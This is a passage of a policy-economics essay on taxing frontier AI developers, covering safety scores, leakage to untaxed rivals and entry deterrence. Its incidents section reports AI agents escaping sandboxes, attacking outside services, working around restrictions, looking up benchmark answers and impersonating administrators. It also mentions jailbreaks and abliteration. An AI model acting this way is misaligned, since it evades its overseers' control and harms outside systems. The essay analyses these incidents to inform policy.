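The American companies' lead is clearest in published policy. All five have a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them, while none of the other four companies has one. But a framework is weak evidence of care. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI's framework doesn't specify who would decide whether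 to hold back a model.

In practice, the three leading companies do much more than the rest. They test versions of their models with the refusals removed, to see what a model could do for a determined attacker, and they pay outsiders to look for flaws. Even so, none of the nine companies ran trials to measure how much its flagship model would help people do serious harm. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing finished. Spending is harder to compare. For example, the institute could not assess how much each company invests in protecting its model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

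Some of the gap in scores may reflect how much companies disclose rather than how careful they are. The institute relies mainly on public documents and acknowledges that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It also sent all nine companies a survey, and the five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) have the five highest scores. Answering earns credit and gives reviewers more evidence of good practice. Chinese companies may lose further points because they work under binding national rules and publish fewer voluntary policies, although the institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese law to reduce this bias.

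The grades for current harms depend less on what a company chooses to publish, because they draw on safety benchmarks and reported incidents. The American lead is smaller on these grades, with the American company ahead in 13 of the 20 pairs, the foreign one ahead in five, and two tied. Z.ai and Alibaba both beat Meta and xAI. In existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling much more capable systems, the leaders are ahead with a D or D+ against an F.

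Dividing one company's score by another's also doesn't give a hazard ratio. Anthropic's score is 5.7 times DeepSeek's, but the points come from a convention for averaging school grades. A company with straight Fs would score zero, so no ratio could be calculated between it and a safer company.

### Tests of models and laboratories

Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring hazard. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined a model that was probably the most capable open-weight one when Z.ai released it in June. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a known jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass safeguards). But it complied with all ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biology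 questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers use in the public versions. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use in its hosted product. This is a fair comparison for misuse, because an attacker can also download the model and run it without filters. It is less informative about how carefully Z.ai runs its hosted product.

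Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, gave a similar result for hacking. CAISI's joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

These tests cover misuse of finished models. A laboratory can also do harm before it releases anything, by losing control of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that its staff use. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information on how the companies monitored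 their agents. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

That finding shows that the covered developers pose some hazard, but it can't be used to rank them. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, let them remove private information, and allowed any of them to withdraw silently. No Chinese company took part.

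Later work had similar limits, even with a single cooperative company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can see little of even the company with the highest safety score, and they have much less evidence about a laboratory that has never given them access.

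### Incidents at covered and uncovered developers

Several of the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened at the large laboratories that would owe a risk tax. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. IFP, an American think tank, cites this as an example of companies already struggling to control new models. It adds that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

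OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Open-weight models have had such incidents too. In August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in Britain by exploiting a configuration error that gave it internet access, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). It did no direct harm. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model went online to find the answers to a benchmark.

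Incident counts can't show that the large American laboratories are the careless ones, because the counts depend partly on what each developer publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and none from DeepSeek. These figures don't show that Anthropic is seven times as dangerous as OpenAI or that DeepSeek is safe.

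Counts of published incidents can mislead. Suppose a covered laboratory has ten incidents in 1,000 units of work and publishes nine of them, while an uncovered laboratory has nine incidents in 300 units and publishes one. The covered laboratory would appear to have nine times as many incidents, although the uncovered laboratory has three times as many per unit of work.

Covered laboratories don't always disclose promptly either. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to coordinate on tasks, sometimes posing as one of its administrators. OpenAI appears to have known about this for months before it became public. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a technical report, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) notes that two independent testing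 organisations released their own analysis.

The incidents show that covered work can't be treated as safe, though they don't establish that covered developers are more dangerous than uncovered ones. The hazard of covered work is the denominator of *k*, so the more dangerous that work is, the lower *k* will be.

### An open-weight developer that gave up some capability

Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is evidence that at least some developers outside the tax take care. Before releasing it in October, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), while trying to keep general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

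The removal made the model worse at exploiting real software flaws. On Moonshot's own test, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks, and the released model solved 81%. A rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%, so Moonshot gave up a lead on this test by making the cuts.

But the released model was far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. Moonshot took more care than before but still released a more dangerous tool, because the gain in ability was about five times the size of the cut. The gain also came quickly. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in the later stages of its training.

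Moonshot also had reasons besides conscience. According to Constantin, the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. A week before the release, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware. If such pressure explains the decision, a developer that an American tax can't reach may still face rules that make it more careful, though American lawmakers don't control those rules.

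### Why a careless follower may be less dangerous than a careful leader

The Kimi example suggests splitting hazard into two parts. Let *A* be the harm a developer's work could do with no precautions at all, and let *q* be the share of that harm its precautions fail to prevent. Hazard is then *A* times *q*, and the hazard ratio is

$$k = \frac{A_{\text{uncovered}}}{A_{\text{covered}}} \times \frac{q_{\text{uncovered}}}{q_{\text{covered}}}$$

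The safety comparisons above mostly concern *q* and provide little evidence about *A*, which is probably higher for the leaders because they have the most capable models.

UK AISI and CAISI provide some numbers for *A*, because they switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure ability alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders' precautions normally prevent 80% of possible harm and Kimi K3's prevent none, so the *q* ratio is 5. The answer then depends heavily on how one measures ability.

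| Measure of hacking ability | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models | Resulting *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps | 3.0 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 | 0.8 |
| Exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 |

Kimi K3 is the more dangerous model in this example if partial attacks do damage, but if only complete attacks do, the American models are slightly more dangerous despite much better safeguards. The network test had no active defenders, so it probably overstates what any of these models could do to a well-protected company.

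Timing matters as well as ability. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal argued that the first developer to reach a new level adds more risk than those who follow, and expected this to hold at least until AI reaches human-level generality. Once a more advanced model exists, the commenter wrote, taxing the training of another model as powerful as ChatGPT would not affect the risk of catastrophe.

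Cybersecurity shows why this could be right. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The first developer with such a model has it while those vulnerabilities are still unpatched, but defenders may have fixed many of them by the time a follower catches up. If a follower's work could do only a tenth as much harm as the leader's, the follower would have to be ten times as careless to be equally dangerous.

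A careful leader can reduce the risk of releasing a capability first by restricting who gets the model while defenders catch up. The difference between the risk added by the first developer and by a follower is also smaller where defences take years to build. IFP calls such fields "offense-dominant" and gives engineered viruses as an example. In these fields, a second developer with the same ability could add nearly as much risk as the first, because it gives more people access to something nobody can yet defend against.

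### Weights that nobody can recall

The main reply to the follower argument is that publishing weights is irreversible. A company that hosts its own model can block a user, monitor for attacks and repair a safeguard. AsiaOne notes that the developer has much less power to do any of this once others have downloaded the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards. CAISI mentions abliteration, which alters a model's internals so that it stops refusing requests, and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

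Careful training helps more than refusals do, because a user can't extract knowledge that the model never learned. Moonshot's removal of data is therefore a stronger precaution than a filter, though a skilled user could presumably train some of the missing ability back in.

The permanence of open weights can raise *k* considerably, though by less than the extra time in use suggests. Suppose a developer finds and fixes a dangerous flaw in its hosted model after three months, while an open-weight model with the same flaw stays in use for three years. The open model is available for 12 times as long, but if the harm the flaw can do each month halves every six months, as defences improve and attackers move on to better models, the open model does only about 3.4 times as much harm in total.

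The permanence of open-weight releases matters mainly for misuse by outsiders and has little to do with a laboratory losing control of agents during its own research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the models, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack. A full estimate of net harm would also have to count the benefits of open weights. Moonshot argues that they help organisations find flaws in their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

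### How large the hazard ratio could be

Combining ability, precautions and permanence gives a rough range for *k*. The table assumes throughout that uncovered developers' precautions let through three times as much of the possible harm as covered developers' do. The factor of three is a guess, as are most of the other numbers. The 0.6 comes from Kimi K3's average progress through the network attack, and the 3.4 from the example of the three-year flaw.

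| Situation | Relative ability to do harm | Relative failure of precautions | Effect of permanence | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control during research, uncovered developer far behind | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Misuse of a hosted model, uncovered developer moderately behind | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Misuse of open weights close to the frontier | 0.9 | 3 | 3.4 | 9.2 |

A range of about 0.3 to 10 for *k* is therefore defensible. The break-even leakage rate is 1/*k*, so a tax could be safe at any plausible leakage rate if *k* is at the low end, or could backfire once leakage passes 10% if *k* is at the high end. Values outside the range are possible. If uncovered developers' precautions were ten times less effective, rather than three times, every figure in the last column would more than triple.

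The evidence suggests that *k* is above 1 for misuse of open-weight models, because their safeguards are weaker in direct tests and users can remove them. There is much less evidence about loss of control. For that risk, *k* could easily be below 1 as long as uncovered developers stay well behind, because the leading developers have the most capable agents and have already lost control of some of them.

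Nobody has measured *k* for any pair of developers. Anyone making a serious attempt would need the kind of access that METR had to four American companies, extended to laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and permission to publish the comparison.

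## How customers move from taxed to untaxed developers

The break-even rule depends as much on the leakage rate as on the hazard ratio. The most familiar way for untaxed developers to replace a taxed firm's work is to win its customers.

A covered developer that owes tax on each sale may raise its price. Some of its customers then buy from an uncovered rival, some use less AI, and the rest pay more. The rival earns more revenue, but frontier work shifts only if the rival spends that revenue on a larger training run. The effect can shrink if the covered developer pays the tax out of its profits, if customers stay, or if the rival earns too little from them to train anything larger.

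### How much of the cut rivals replace

Economists often model a market with few sellers as quantity competition, in which each firm decides how much to sell and the price adjusts until buyers take the total amount. In the standard model, each unit sold counts as a unit of risky work, which is a simplification for AI.

Suppose the products are identical and each extra unit on the market lowers the price by one. If covered firms sell *X* in total and uncovered firms sell *Y*, the price is

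$$P = a - X - Y$$

where *a* is the price at which nobody would buy. An uncovered firm with unit cost *c* that already sells *y* units gains *P* − *c* by selling one more, but the extra unit also lowers the price by one on the *y* units it was selling anyway. It therefore stops expanding when *P* − *c* = *y*. Adding this up over *m* uncovered firms, whose unit costs sum to *C*, gives

$$Y = m(a - X - Y) - C \quad\text{and so}\quad Y = \frac{m(a - X) - C}{m + 1}$$

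Each unit that covered firms cut from *X* raises *Y* by *m*/(*m* + 1), which is the leakage rate in Fowlie's model:

$$L = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

One uncovered rival replaces half of the output that taxed developers cut, and four replace 80%. These shares don't depend on the tax rate, the number of covered firms or anyone's costs, as long as no firm enters or leaves. With four uncovered rivals, the tax increases total risk if the hazard ratio is above 1.25.

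Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, derives the same formula and then relaxes its assumptions. If products are only partly interchangeable, the leakage rate becomes

$$L = s \cdot \frac{m}{m+1}$$

where *s* runs from 0 for products that don't compete at all to 1 for identical ones. If firms with identical products compete by undercutting each other instead of choosing quantities, the taxed firms lose all their customers and leakage is 100%.

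Leakage also depends on the shape of demand. In one of Ritz's examples, buyers cut back only a little as the price rises, and the one untaxed firm earns more by selling less at the higher price. Leakage is −25% because the untaxed firm cuts its output as well.

### A careful firm and a careless rival

To see what the formula means for risk, suppose two firms sell identical products at a price of *P* = 10 − *Q*, where *Q* is their combined output. The careful firm has a unit cost of 2 and a hazard of 1. The careless firm has a unit cost of 1, perhaps because it skips safety work, and a hazard of 3.

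With no tax, the careful firm's best output is (8 − *q*)/2 if its rival sells *q*, and the careless firm's is (9 − *q*)/2. Both conditions hold when the careful firm sells 2.33 units and the careless firm sells 3.33. The price is then 4.33, and total risk is 2.33 × 1 + 3.33 × 3 = 12.33. A tax of 1 per unit raises the cost of each firm that owes it, and solving again with the higher costs gives the other rows of the table.

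| Who pays a tax of 1 per unit | Careful firm's output | Careless firm's output | Price | Careful firm's share | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.33 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 41% | 12.33 |
| Both firms | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 40% | 11.00 |
| Careful firm alone | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.67 | 31% | 12.67 |
| Careless firm alone | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 50% | 10.67 |

A tax shifts work to the less careful firm mainly when that firm is exempt. Taxing both firms barely changes their shares of the work, while taxing only the careful firm lowers its share by ten percentage points. The selection effect adds 0.12 to risk when both firms pay and 1.06 when only the careful firm does. The larger increase outweighs the benefit of lower total output, so risk ends up higher than with no tax.

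Incomplete coverage can also reduce risk. Risk in the table is lowest when the tax covers only the careless firm, which is roughly what supporters of the entry argument hope a tax would do.

The tax on both firms still favours the careless one slightly, because its costs are lower. Each firm cuts its output by a third of a unit, which is 14% of the careful firm's sales but only 10% of the careless firm's. A heavier tax increases the careless firm's advantage. At 7 per unit, the careful firm sells nothing, while the careless firm still sells one unit. If the careful firm had the lower costs, perhaps because it was larger, the same tax would increase its share instead.

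The tax also shifts profit from the careful firm to the careless one. Each firm's profit in this model is the square of its output, so taxing only the careful firm cuts its profit from 5.4 to 2.8 and raises the careless firm's from 11.1 to 13.4. The careless firm therefore starts the next round of training with a fifth more profit than before, and the careful firm with about half as much.

These results depend on the two products being identical. If they were only half interchangeable (*s* = 0.5), leakage would be 25% instead of 50%, and taxing only the careful firm would lower risk by 0.13 instead of raising it by 0.33.

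### Leakage in other industries

Estimates of leakage in other industries range from almost none to very high. One reason is that some taxed firms can respond only by producing less, while others can become cleaner. Ritz points out that the regulated plants could not become cleaner in Fowlie's simulation of the Californian electricity market, where leakage was high.

Ritz estimates leakage for sheet steel using the European market in 2004, the year before the carbon market began, when 12 European producers and three foreign suppliers sold this steel. Only the European producers would then have to pay for their emissions. With linear demand, *m* = 3 gives leakage of 75% if the European firms can only cut output. If they also reduce their emissions per tonne by about 20%, leakage falls to about 25% to 30%, because they keep more of their customers and the sales they do lose account for less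 of the total cut in emissions. An AI developer could respond in a similar way only if its tax bill fell when it became safer, which would not happen under a flat tax on sales.

Leakage also depends on how easily outside suppliers can reach the market. Cement is heavy and expensive to move over land, so American producers near a port face much more foreign competition than those inland. Fowlie and colleagues fitted a model of the industry to data from 1980 to 2006 and estimated that a 1% rise in price lowers demand by about 2% and raises imports by about 2.5%. Imports supplied 65% of the cement in Seattle and none in Denver. The estimates therefore imply that under a small carbon tax, imports would replace about 45% of the lost domestic output in Seattle, 20% in a city where they supply a fifth of the cement, and none in Denver.

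Fowlie and colleagues also calculated the carbon price that would be best for society if each tonne of carbon dioxide did $55 of harm. It was $21 inland and $5 on the coast. Both are below $55 because cement firms with little competition already produce too little, and the coastal price is lower because of leakage.

In their model, leakage also takes time to appear. When they held the size of every plant fixed, a carbon price below $15 hardly changed the price of cement, because many plants were running at full capacity and earned less instead of raising prices. Once firms could close or shrink plants, even a low carbon price reduced capacity. A study of the first year after a tax could therefore find almost no leakage and underestimate how much there would be by the tenth year.

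Their figures for foreign emissions may still be too high, because they assume that every extra tonne of imports is an extra tonne produced. A foreign plant might instead divert cement from other buyers. Similarly, an untaxed AI laboratory that is short of chips may have to turn away some customers to serve new ones, in which case its total work hardly grows.

The European carbon market provides the best evidence of low leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014, including 261 that owned plants needing emissions permits. If the 261 had moved production abroad to avoid the cost, Europe's share of their emissions would have fallen faster than it did for the others. The study found no sign of this and ruled out leakage rates above 14%. The regulated companies even reduced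 their emissions outside Europe, possibly because they used the same cleaner technology everywhere.

This is reassuring about one kind of leakage, but not about losing customers to rivals. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues measured emissions that moved within a company, and say that firms might also lose market share to foreign competitors. The AI equivalent of what they measured is a developer training its models in another country to avoid an electricity tax, which Faivre and Cen expect some companies to consider. This probably wouldn't raise risk much, because the same developer would do the same work with about the same care.

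Other studies of leakage between firms have had mixed results. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that Naegele and Zaklan found no increase in Europe's net imports caused by the carbon market. But Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries with emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8% more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without targets.

The cost to European firms was also modest, and many of the most exposed ones received free permits. Carbon prices in heavy industry were low almost everywhere. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* covers aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries and finds that the average plant faced a price of $1.40 a tonne in January 2015 and $11 in December 2021. Low leakage at these prices is weak evidence of how much leakage a heavy tax would cause.

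When the burden is larger and customers can move easily, many can shift to less regulated firms, as happened in American mortgage lending. After the financial crisis, banks faced tighter capital requirements, stricter supervision and many lawsuits. Lenders that take no deposits, known as shadow banks, escaped most of this. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2017) that shadow banks' share of new mortgages grew from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015.

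To separate regulation from other causes, the researchers compared counties and found that shadow banks gained most where the banks hit harder by the new rules had been important. Using a model of the market, they attributed about 60% of the shadow banks' growth (roughly 12 of the 20 percentage points) to regulation and about 30% to better online technology.

Buchak and colleagues do not give a leakage rate, but they say shadow banks only partly filled the gaps that banks left. The shift was largest among riskier borrowers. By 2015, shadow banks had 75% of the market for government-insured loans to people with weaker credit. They could grow quickly because they did not need deposits and sold most of their loans, often with guarantees from government-backed companies. An uncovered AI developer cannot grow as easily, because it needs chips to serve more customers.

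Lending also shows that customers don't always move to save money. Online shadow banks charged interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher than other lenders and still gained customers, apparently because applying was more convenient.

### How readily AI customers switch

Transport costs protect a cement plant in Denver from distant competitors, but AI has no transport costs to protect a taxed developer. Much of the evidence on how customers behave comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can use hundreds of models through a single interface and switch between them with little effort.

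Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used OpenRouter's records to estimate how usage responds to price. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model and charge for access, so several companies often sell the same model at different prices. The researchers compared these hosts day by day and found that when a host raised its price by 1%, its usage fell by about 1.1%.

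That is a weak response for what is supposedly the same product. One reason may be that hosts differ in ways that matter to buyers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that speed, reliability and even answer quality vary between hosts of the same model. It also reports that more expensive hosts tend to be faster, but that price doesn't show whether a host is good enough for a particular task. Customers therefore have to test a new host before they can trust it, and a small saving may not be worth the trouble.

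The figure of 1.1 is also an imperfect guide to the effects of a tax. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many customers, so some of the measured response reflects the software's rules rather than customers' decisions. More importantly, the estimate covers switching between hosts of one open-weight model, whereas a risk tax would push customers from one model to another. That response would probably be weaker, since models differ from each other more than hosts do.

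*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, gives a much lower estimate, in which a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But it compares different models, and expensive models tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price. When Demirer and colleagues left out their adjustment for differences between models, their estimate fell from 1.1 to 0.55. The true response to a tax probably lies between the two studies' figures, though neither study measures it directly.

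OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the most price-sensitive part of the market because they chose a service designed for switching. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and they probably switch more slowly once they have tested a model and built it into their systems.

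In records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others gave more than 90% of their business to one model.

Customers move quickly when a better model appears. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while rival companies' models lost little. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model for programmers, gained a large share of the market within weeks of its release in August 2025, but use of other models did not immediately drop.

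A taxed developer may therefore lose more business by releasing models later than by charging more. Most customers will probably stay if the tax raises the developer's prices by 3%, but if the tax also delays its next model by several months, much of the growth in usage could go to whoever releases a better one first.

### Open-weight models and the price gap

Customers who want to avoid the tax have an obvious alternative in open-weight models, since taxes on sales often don't apply to the developers of these models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter usage rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Their data end before the stronger open-weight models of 2026, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and OpenRouter is only part of the market, so today's share could be quite different.

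Demirer and colleagues estimated that open-weight models already cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with similar scores on standard tests, and the gap is again about 90% in the version of their paper published in 2026. Yet closed models still accounted for three quarters of usage at the end of 2025. Customers evidently value something that the tests don't measure, such as reliability, privacy, support or a familiar brand. A 3% tax is unlikely to persuade them to leave closed models when a 90% discount hasn't.

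A tax would mainly move customers who are already close to switching. The economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that people with low-value uses will choose a cheap open model and people with high-value uses will stay with a premium one, so a closed developer has to compete for the users in between.

A small tax might move few customers, as an invented example shows. A closed model costs $10 per million tokens and an open one costs $1, so a customer stays with the closed model if it is worth at least $9 more to them. If this extra value is spread evenly among customers from $0 to $36, a quarter of them choose the open model, as on OpenRouter. If the closed developer then passes on a 3% tax in full, its price rises to $10.30 and it loses 0.8% of all customers. With a 50% tax, its price rises to $15 and it loses 14%.

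In this example, every customer who leaves the taxed model switches to the untaxed one, so leakage in usage is 100%. But very few customers leave at the lower tax rate. A tax that causes little switching can do little harm even if its leakage rate is high, but it also does little good because it hardly reduces the use of taxed models.

Business budgets support the view that a low tax rate would have little effect. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Even if all of that spending were taxable, a 3% tax would add about $62 per employee, compared with a planned increase of $710.

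Competition is closer at the cheap end of the market. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in the open-weight share in late 2025 to popular closed models such as Grok Code Fast 1. If cheap closed models and open ones compete for the same new customers, taxing the closed models could presumably send more of those customers to the open ones. The number of serious competitors has also grown. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. If the tax doesn't cover some of the newcomers, the formula *m*/(*m* + 1) implies more leakage than a few years ago.

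### From lost sales to a rival's training run

Customers who reduce their use of a taxed developer do not always switch to an untaxed one. Suppose that a taxed developer with $10 billion in revenue passes on a 3% tax in full and that usage falls by 1.1% for each 1% rise in price. It loses about 3.3% of its usage, worth $330 million at the old prices. If half of that usage moves to untaxed developers and the other half disappears, the untaxed developers gain usage worth about $165 million at those prices.

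The uncovered developer gains $165 million if it is a closed laboratory with similar prices. If it publishes open weights at a tenth of the price, the same customers pay $16.5 million, and much of that goes to hosting companies, which can download the weights and sell access themselves. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies selling access to models on OpenRouter by December 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. If half of the $16.5 million reaches the developer, it gains about $8 million.

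The last column of the table shows the leakage rate in frontier work, assuming that every developer spends the same share of its revenue on training and gets the same amount of work per dollar.

| Where the customers go | What they pay there | What the developer receives | Leakage in frontier work | Break-even hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory with similar prices | $165 million | $165 million | 50% | 2 |
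| Open-weight model at a tenth of the price | $16.5 million | $8.25 million | 2.5% | 40 |

Open-weight models had the highest hazard ratio in the earlier estimates, about 9 for misuse of models close to the frontier. That is far below 40, so in this example the tax reduces risk even though half of the lost customers move to an untaxed rival. The extra customers themselves add little danger, because anyone who wanted to misuse the weights could already download them. An untaxed closed laboratory, such as a fast-growing start-up, is a larger worry if it charges nearly as much as the leaders and keeps what it earns.

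The result for open weights depends heavily on the assumption about costs. If an open-weight developer could do ten times as much frontier work per dollar, leakage would be 25% and the break-even hazard ratio would fall to 4. With a hazard ratio of 9, the tax would then raise risk.

Sales also fund only part of frontier training. Unprofitable laboratories such as OpenAI depend on investors, who back a laboratory partly because it might beat its rivals to much larger profits later. So an open-weight developer that gains millions of users but little revenue may still find it easier to raise money.

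The taxed laboratory may not raise its prices. Demirer and colleagues found that closed developers rarely change a model's price after launch and often charge the same price for the next version. In a typical week, price changes affected about 0.9% of closed-model usage, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. A laboratory that kept its prices fixed would lose no customers because of the tax, but it would have $300 million less to spend on training and safety. At low tax rates, that reduction in funds could affect frontier work more than any change in customer behavior.

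## Which entrants a tax keeps out

A tax can also deter developers from starting at all. Supporters of the entry argument expect this to make frontier AI safer, because they think the developers that couldn't afford the tax would also be the least careful. They also expect that keeping these developers out would ease some of the competitive pressure on the leaders, at little cost to established firms.

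An AI risk tax can reduce risk by limiting entry only if it deters developers who would otherwise have entered, and only if those developers are careless. Neither condition is certain to hold.

### Why a tax on compute may keep nobody out

Economists often model a race as a lottery contest, in which each developer buys compute and its chance of winning equals its share of all the compute bought. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *p* a developer's chance of winning, *X* the total compute and *c* the price of a unit. One more unit raises the developer's chance by (1 − *p*)/*X*, so it keeps buying until

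$$\frac{(1-p)V}{X} = c$$

It buys *pX* units, so it spends *p*(1 − *p*)*V* in total. Subtracting this from its expected winnings gives its reward for taking part:

$$pV - p(1-p)V = p^2V$$

With *N* equal developers, each has a chance of 1/*N* and a reward of *V*/*N*².

Suppose winning is worth $90 billion and entering costs $10 billion, for staff, data and a first model. Each of three equal developers spends $20 billion on compute and expects $30 billion in winnings. The remaining $10 billion just covers the cost of entry. If a fourth developer entered, each would have only $5.6 billion left after paying for compute, which is less than the cost of entry, so the fourth stays out.

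If the government taxes compute at one third of its price, each developer still spends $20 billion, but $5 billion of that is tax and only $15 billion buys compute. Its rivals cut their compute by the same proportion, so its chance of winning is still one in three, its reward is still $10 billion, and no developer leaves.

A flat charge of $5 billion per developer changes who enters because it raises the cost of entry to $15 billion. If three developers enter, each can earn less than that, but if only two enter, each can earn $22.5 billion.

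| Tax | Developers | Compute bought by each | Total compute | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | $20 billion | $60 billion | $0 |
| One third of the price of compute | 3 | $15 billion | $45 billion | $15 billion |
| Flat $5 billion per developer | 2 | $22.5 billion | $45 billion | $10 billion |

Both taxes cut total compute by a quarter. Under the flat charge, though, the two remaining developers each do more work than before.

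The number of developers changes in whole steps. If *F* is the cost of entry including any flat charge, the race supports the largest whole number *N* for which *N*² is no greater than *V*/*F*. In the example, three developers only just break even, so any charge would remove one, but it would take a charge of more than $12.5 billion to remove a second. If entry had cost $6 billion instead of $10 billion, a charge of up to $4 billion would not have removed any developers.

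The tax on compute leaves entry unchanged only if every developer pays it and none needs a minimum amount of compute. If the $10 billion cost of entry is the price of a training run large enough to compete, a 50% tax adds $5 billion to it and removes one developer, just as the flat charge did. If two of the three developers pay a 20% tax and the third is exempt, the reward falls to $7.8 billion for each covered developer and rises to $15.3 billion for the exempt one. Entry costs $10 billion, so one of the covered developers leaves.

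In Naudé and Dimitri's model, taxing the prize also deters entry. A 20% tax on the $90 billion prize lowers the reward for each of three developers to $8 billion, so only two enter.

### Poor odds and poor safety

A charge that removes one developer removes the one with the poorest odds. If developer *i* pays *cᵢ* for each unit of progress and *C* is the sum of all the developers' unit costs, its chance of winning is

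$$p_i = 1 - \frac{(N-1)\,c_i}{C}$$

If two leading developers each have a unit cost of 1 and a third has a unit cost of 1.2, each leader has a 37.5% chance of winning and an expected payoff of $12.7 billion before entry costs. The third has a 25% chance and an expected payoff of $5.6 billion. All three enter if entry costs $5 billion. A flat tax of $1 billion raises that cost to $6 billion, which keeps only the third developer out.

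An entrant's costs might be higher because it is new and short of money. Lenders charge more to a company with no record, and chip suppliers give better terms to larger customers. The same conditions could also make the entrant careless, since it has little cash for safety tests, backers who need results soon, and no established business that a scandal would ruin.

But a laboratory's costs might also be higher because it is careful. It makes less progress per dollar if it tests each AI model for months, pays for stronger security and holds back a release until it has fixed the known flaws. In the economic model, this laboratory and the careless start-up have the same odds and drop out at the same tax level.

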